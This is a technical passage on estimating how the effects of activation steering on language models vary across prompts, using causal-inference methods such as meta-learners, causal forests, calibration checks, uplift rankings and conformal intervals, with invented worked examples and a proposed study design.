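Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017) point out in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* that if we could observe each individual's treatment effect, we could regress it on the individual's features. We can't observe these effects in people, but we can run a language model on the same prompt with and without steering. A researcher can therefore compute D = Y₁ − Y₀ for each prompt and fit any regression model to predict D from the prompt's features x.

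Testing the model is also easier in a steering study. Wager and Athey note that researchers generally cannot check predicted effects directly on a test set, because they never see both outcomes. With steering, researchers can compare predicted and measured effects on new prompts.

Künzel and colleagues split the expected squared error of a predicted effect into two parts:

E[(D − τ̂(x))²] = E[(D − τ(x))²] + E[(τ(x) − τ̂(x))²]

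where τ(x) is the true average effect among prompts with features x, and τ̂(x) is its estimate. More data can shrink the second part. The first part remains until somebody finds better features or, with sampled answers, reduces the noise. In the invented dataset where the answer letter explained 2.25 of a total variance of 3.25, a perfect estimate for each letter would still miss by about 1 logit on a typical prompt.

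The outcome without steering is an obvious feature to include, but it can create a false correlation with the steering effect when it is measured from sampled answers. Suppose every prompt has the same true baseline and steering does nothing. Prompts whose unsteered answers happen to score high will still tend to show a negative effect, because that score is subtracted in Y₁ − Y₀. Regressing the effect on the measured baseline gives an expected slope of about −1, which looks like strong evidence that steering hurts prompts with high baselines. Using separate batches of unsteered answers for the feature and the effect removes this false correlation.

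Another temptation is to use the whole unsteered activation as the features. Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, cite a worst-case limit on how fast the error of any such estimate can shrink. With N examples, d features and a function with p bounded derivatives, the error shrinks no faster than

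N^(−p/(2p + d))

For p = 1, a million prompts reduce this factor to 0.14 with five features, but only to 0.997 with the 4,096 numbers in a Llama 2 7B activation. Learning is much easier if real effects depend on only a few directions, but nobody can assume that in advance. It is safer to start with a short list of features, such as the activation's length and its position along the steering vector.

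### One outcome per prompt

An operator can usually rerun a stored prompt with and without steering. This doesn't work if privacy rules kept the prompt out of the logs, or if the outcome is something a user did, such as complaining or asking again. Each log entry then has an outcome either with steering or without it, but not both, so the other methods are needed.

They rest on two conditions. The decision to steer must depend only on recorded features and chance, and every kind of prompt must have some chance of going either way. A classifier that always steers prompts above a threshold violates the second condition, because the logs contain no unsteered prompts like those it steers. Steering at random with a known probability e(x) satisfies both. It also gives a simple formula, which Wager and Athey describe as the basis of methods that weight each outcome by the probability of treatment:

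τ(x) = E[ YW/e(x) − Y(1 − W)/(1 − e(x)) | x ]

where W is 1 if the prompt received steering and 0 if it did not.

Meta-learners estimate the effect of steering with ordinary prediction models. The S-learner fits a single model μ̂(x, w) to all the data and subtracts its prediction without steering (w = 0) from its prediction with steering (w = 1). The T-learner fits one model to the steered prompts and another to the unsteered ones, then subtracts the second model's prediction from the first's. The T-learner can make the effect appear to vary when it doesn't. Künzel and colleagues describe a treatment with a constant effect of 1, tested on ten treated units and many controls. Ten units support only a simple model, while the controls suit a more complicated one, so the estimated effect has jumps that come only from the control model.

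Their own method, the X-learner, has three steps:

1. Fit μ̂₁ to the steered prompts and μ̂₀ to the unsteered ones.
2. Estimate an effect for each prompt by filling in its missing outcome, which gives Y − μ̂₀(x) for steered prompts and μ̂₁(x) − Y for unsteered ones.
3. Fit one model, τ̂₁, to the estimated effects of the steered prompts and another, τ̂₀, to those of the unsteered prompts, and combine them as g τ̂₀(x) + (1 − g) τ̂₁(x).

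Künzel and colleagues recommend using the probability of treatment as the weight g. If an operator tries a new vector on 1% of traffic, g is 0.01, and the result depends almost entirely on τ̂₁. Missing outcomes for that model are filled in with μ̂₀, which was trained on the other 99%. In the simulations by Künzel and colleagues, no meta-learner was best in every setting.

A causal forest, Wager and Athey's method, groups similar prompts with decision trees. Each tree splits the prompts by their features until every final group, or leaf, is small. The estimated effect for a prompt is the difference within its leaf:

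τ̂(x) = mean Y of steered prompts in the leaf − mean Y of unsteered prompts in the leaf

The forest averages this over many trees, each grown on a random subsample. Trees tend to pick splits that exaggerate chance differences, so Wager and Athey require "honesty", which means that a tree can use each outcome to choose splits or to estimate effects, but not both. One version uses half the subsample to choose splits that make the estimated effects vary as much as possible, and the other half to estimate the effects.

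When the decision to steer was not random, *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests* (2019) first uses two ordinary forests to predict the outcome, m̂(x), and the treatment, ê(x). It then builds on an objective that looks for the effect function minimising

Σᵢ [(Yᵢ − m̂(xᵢ)) − (Wᵢ − ê(xᵢ)) τ(xᵢ)]²

The method compares the part of the outcome that the features do not predict with the part of the steering decision that they do not predict. It cannot correct for unrecorded reasons for steering.

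The confidence intervals from these methods call for particular caution. In *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, Lei and Candès (2020) simulated 1,000 units with 10 or 100 features, only two of which affected the average outcome. The 95% intervals from causal forests and the X-learner contained the true conditional average effect much less than 95% of the time in every setting. The theory behind those intervals applies to very large samples, and 1,000 units were evidently too few.

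In conversation logs, steering one turn changes the text that the model reads in the next, so their effects are not independent. Randomising whole conversations avoids this problem. Yang, Liu and Huang (2026), in *Evaluating Uplift Modeling under Structural Biases*, simulated this kind of spillover in marketing data, along with unrecorded causes and errors in the features. Models that predicted individual effects well were not always good at choosing whom to treat, so a study should test both.

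### Calibration and sorted groups

Chernozhukov and colleagues do not assume that a machine-learning model estimates the effects correctly. They train it on one part of the data, treat its predictions S(x) as a rough guide, and use the other part to find out what the guide is worth. The first check fits the line

τ(x) ≈ β₁ + β₂ (S(x) − mean of S)

When both outcomes are available, this is a regression of measured effects on predicted ones. The slope β₂ is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are unrelated to the true effects. Suppose a model predicts effects of 3 and −1 for two equal groups, and the measured averages are 2 and 0. Then β₂ is 0.5, because the model ranks the groups correctly but predicts twice the measured difference between them. A β₂ clearly different from 0 shows that effects vary and that S captures some of the variation. A value near 0 may mean only that the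 features are poor.

The second check sorts the held-out units by predicted effect, divides them into groups and averages the actual effect in each. Testing whether all the groups have the same average is another way to check whether the effect varies. Chernozhukov and colleagues expect the averages to rise with the predictions, but *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) does not assume this, which is sensible when the predictions may be poor. *Group Average Treatment Effects for Observational Studies* (2019) extends the method to data without random assignment. Comparing the features of the top and bottom groups shows an operator what the badly affected prompts have in common.

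The results depend on how the data are split, and a researcher could keep splitting until they got a result they liked. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore repeat the analysis over many random splits. They report the median estimate, twice the median p-value, and an interval from the median lower bound to the median upper bound. This lowers the guaranteed confidence level from 95% to 90%. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) presents a newer theory for combining splits and applies it to sorted groups.

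### Choosing which prompts to steer

Here is an invented example. A model sorts held-out prompts into five equal groups, whose measured average effects are 1.9, 1.3, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.4 logits. The overall average is 0.8. The operator can steer only the groups with the highest predicted effects and leave the others alone:

| Groups steered | Average effect on steered prompts | Advantage over the overall average | Gain averaged over all prompts |
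|---|---|---|---|
| Top one | 1.90 | 1.10 | 0.38 |
| Top two | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Top three | 1.37 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Top four | 1.10 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| All five | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |

Leaving the last group unsteered raises the average gain over all prompts only from 0.80 to 0.88, but it may prevent many reversals. If effects within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, steering every prompt moves 27% of them the wrong way. Leaving out the last group cuts this to 14% of all prompts, although steering would have helped 34% of the prompts in that group.

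The best rule also depends on how much steering damages the text. If the operator considers the damage on each steered prompt as bad as losing 0.5 logits, steering the top three groups is best, with a net gain of 0.52 compared with 0.48 for four. In general, the operator should steer a group when the expected benefit exceeds the expected damage.

The table's third column is the quantity that Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, use to judge a ranking. For the top share u of units,

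TOC(u) = average effect in the top share u − overall average effect

They summarise the curve with a weighted area under it. Equal weights give AUTOC, about 0.65 in this example, and weights proportional to u give the Qini coefficient, 0.22. A ranking unrelated to the effects scores zero on both. Both measures use only the order of the units, so an operator can compare a complicated effect model with a simple rule, such as steering the prompts with the lowest unsteered logit differences first.

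AUTOC gives the most weight to prompts at the top of the ranking, but an operator worried about reversals cares about those at the bottom. Defining the treatment as switching steering off solves this, because the prompts that steering harms most then rank first.

Researchers may also find no detectable variation in effects. Yadlowsky and colleagues found no significant evidence of varying effects in two blood-pressure trials, but robust evidence in a large marketing trial. The operator should choose the rule for which prompts to steer on one set of prompts and measure its gain on another, because even if five groups of prompts have identical true effects, one will have the lowest measured effect by chance, and excluding it will seem to improve results on those same prompts.

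### Intervals for a single prompt

A group average gives no range for the next prompt. Conformal prediction does, and its simplest form suits data with both outcomes. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, set out the steps, which for steering become:

1. Fit a model τ̂(x) of the per-prompt effect on half of the prompts.
2. On the other half, compute how far each measured effect lies from its prediction, |D − τ̂(x)|.
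3. For coverage of 1 − ε with n prompts in that half, take the k-th smallest of these errors, where k is (1 − ε)(n + 1) rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new prompt, report τ̂(x) − q to τ̂(x) + q.

With 199 prompts in the second half and 90% coverage, q is the 180th smallest error. If q is 1.2 logits, a predicted effect of 1.9 gives an interval from 0.7 to 3.1, and the operator can steer with some confidence. A predicted effect of 0.3 gives an interval from −0.9 to 1.5, so the effect could be positive or negative. The coverage guarantee holds even if the model predicts effects poorly, but the intervals will then be wide.

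Lei and Candès extend the method to data with one outcome per unit. Their simplest version builds an interval for each potential outcome and combines them:

[lowest Y₁ − highest Y₀, highest Y₁ − lowest Y₀]

This assumes the worst combination, so it tends to be too wide. Their nested version uses half the data to learn how to build intervals for the missing outcomes. For each case in the other half, it combines such an interval with the observed outcome to get an interval for the effect, then learns to predict these effect intervals from features. The predicted intervals may still be too wide to act on. In data simulated from a trial of a school programme, they saw some evidence of positive individual effects only when they accepted coverage below 75%. Running each prompt both with and without steering avoids much of this difficulty, because both outcomes are then observed.

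### A study design for steering

A study could combine these methods as follows:

1. Write down the vectors, layer, two or three strengths, main outcome and a short list of interactions before running anything.
2. Measure the features on the unsteered model.
3. Run each prompt without steering, with the vector and with a random vector of the same length, sampling several answers each time to separate real variation from noise.
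4. Set aside some prompts, and all the data for some concepts.
5. Fit separate models for the effect on the behaviour and the effect on coherence.
6. Check calibration, sorted groups and rankings on the held-out data.
7. Choose a rule for which prompts to steer, and test it once on data that no earlier step has used.

Useful features would include the prompt's language, format and topic, its unsteered logit difference, and the length of its activation at the steering layer. They should also include directional agreement and separation, the two predictors from Braun and colleagues, though these help only to compare concepts. If the rule is for live use, the operator must be able to measure every feature at that point. This would usually exclude the letter of the target answer, which is available in a benchmark but rarely in a conversation.

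Which kind of held-out data matters depends on how the predictions will be used. An operator who will keep using the same vector needs predictions that work on new prompts, while someone forecasting how a new vector will behave needs them to work on new concepts, where SteerBoost's scores fell. A random split would hide this drop because it would put prompts from the same concept in both the training and test sets.

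The margins of error must also allow for the fact that prompts for the same concept share a vector. Suppose a study has 50 concepts with 100 prompts each, and effects vary with a standard deviation of 1 between concepts and another 1 within them. Treating the 5,000 effects as independent gives a standard error for the overall average of √(2/5,000), or 0.02. The correct figure is

√(1/50 + 1/5,000) = 0.14

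which is seven times as large. Doubling the number of prompts per concept leaves it at 0.14, while doubling the number of concepts reduces it to 0.10. In practice, the researcher can resample whole concepts many times and see how much the results change. If every concept uses the same prompts, as in ASTEER, the analysis must also allow for what each prompt contributes across concepts. Partial pooling, which Bi and colleagues describe, applies the shrinkage explained earlier to each concept's estimate, most strongly where the data are sparse.

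### Why coherent answers alone mislead

Discarding incoherent answers before measuring the behaviour can make steering appear to have an effect that it doesn't have, because steering itself affects which answers are coherent.

In an invented example with 100 prompts, the unsteered model agrees with the user on 50 and disagrees on 50, always coherently. Steering changes none of these choices, so its true effect on agreement is zero, but it makes 40 of the disagreeing answers incoherent. Among the coherent steered answers, 50 agree and 10 disagree, so the agreement rate appears to rise from 50% to 83%.

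Keeping only the prompts with coherent answers in both conditions gives the right result in this example, because the model agrees on 50 of those 60 prompts with or without steering. However, those 60 are not typical of the 100, and an operator cannot identify them before steering. With sampled answers, the bias can also return within a single prompt if steering garbles disagreeing answers more often than agreeing ones.

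The safer approach is to keep every answer and treat coherence as a second outcome. The study can then report the vector's effect on coherence and, separately, its effect on the share of answers that are coherent and show the behaviour. In the example, the vector lowers coherence from 100% to 60% and leaves that share at 50%.

### Why early steered activations are not pre-treatment features

SteerBoost's early activations can predict the outcome, but steering has already affected them. Fu and Slough distinguish moderators, which exist before the treatment and may change its effect, from mediators, through which the treatment acts. Lei and Candès likewise exclude post-treatment variables from the features an analysis adjusts for.

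Suppose a vector makes the model agree with users only by making it start its answer with "Absolutely". With or without steering, the model agrees if its answer starts with that word and disagrees otherwise, so the first word predicts agreement perfectly. But comparing steered and unsteered answers with the same first word would show no effect of steering, because the comparison holds constant the word that steering changes.

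The same objection applies to activations computed from sampled steered tokens. A steered trial pass over the prompt alone is a borderline case. Its result depends only on the prompt, the vector and the strength, so a researcher could compute it for every prompt and use it to sort them. But the pass already applies the treatment, so its result is not a feature measured beforehand. A different strength would require a new pass and might sort the prompts differently.

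### Guarantees on average, new contexts and rare failures

Conformal intervals contain the true value at the promised rate across all prompts, but the rate for a particular kind of prompt may differ. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose 95% intervals are always wrong for patients under 25 but right often enough for older patients to reach 95% overall. No method can guarantee useful intervals for every individual without assumptions about the data. Guaranteeing 95% coverage in every possible group that makes up at least a tenth of the population requires intervals about as wide as ordinary 99.5% intervals, which are 43% wider than 95% intervals if errors are normally distributed. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) describes the same limits. A practical compromise is to name a few groups in advance, such as languages or answer formats, and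 calibrate the intervals separately for each.

The average guarantee can also fail among the prompts an operator chooses to steer. With 90% coverage, about 100 intervals in 1,000 miss the true effect. If only 200 intervals lie wholly above zero and the operator steers those prompts, all 100 misses could be among them. The operator should measure the reversal rate among the selected prompts directly.

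In new contexts, even the average guarantee may not hold. Lei and Candès's method can correct for a different mix of prompts by weighting the calibration data. For example, questions in Korean count double if they are twice as common in use as in the study. This works only if prompts with the same recorded features respond to steering as before. Pinto found that a new system prompt or an agent format can change how the same prompts respond to steering, and weighting the old data will not reveal that change.

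Rare failures are the hardest to study. Rehill and Biddle (2024), in *Heterogeneous treatment effect estimation with high-dimensional data in public policy evaluation*, used a causal forest with 1,936 features to reanalyse a trial of cash payments to families in Morocco. They studied mathematics scores instead of the trial's main outcome, because that outcome was rare and their sample was small. They called searching for varying effects on it "at best fruitless and at worst misleading". A steering study could similarly measure the logit difference for a rare harmful answer instead of whether the answer appears, though a shift in the logits might not identify the prompts on which the model gives that answer.

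If steering causes a serious failure on one prompt in 1,000, a study of 5,000 prompts will contain about five failures, too few to learn what they have in common. A study of 3,000 has a 5% chance of containing none. To find such failures, researchers have to search deliberately for prompts that trigger them, but they can't use those prompts to estimate how common the failures are in ordinary use.
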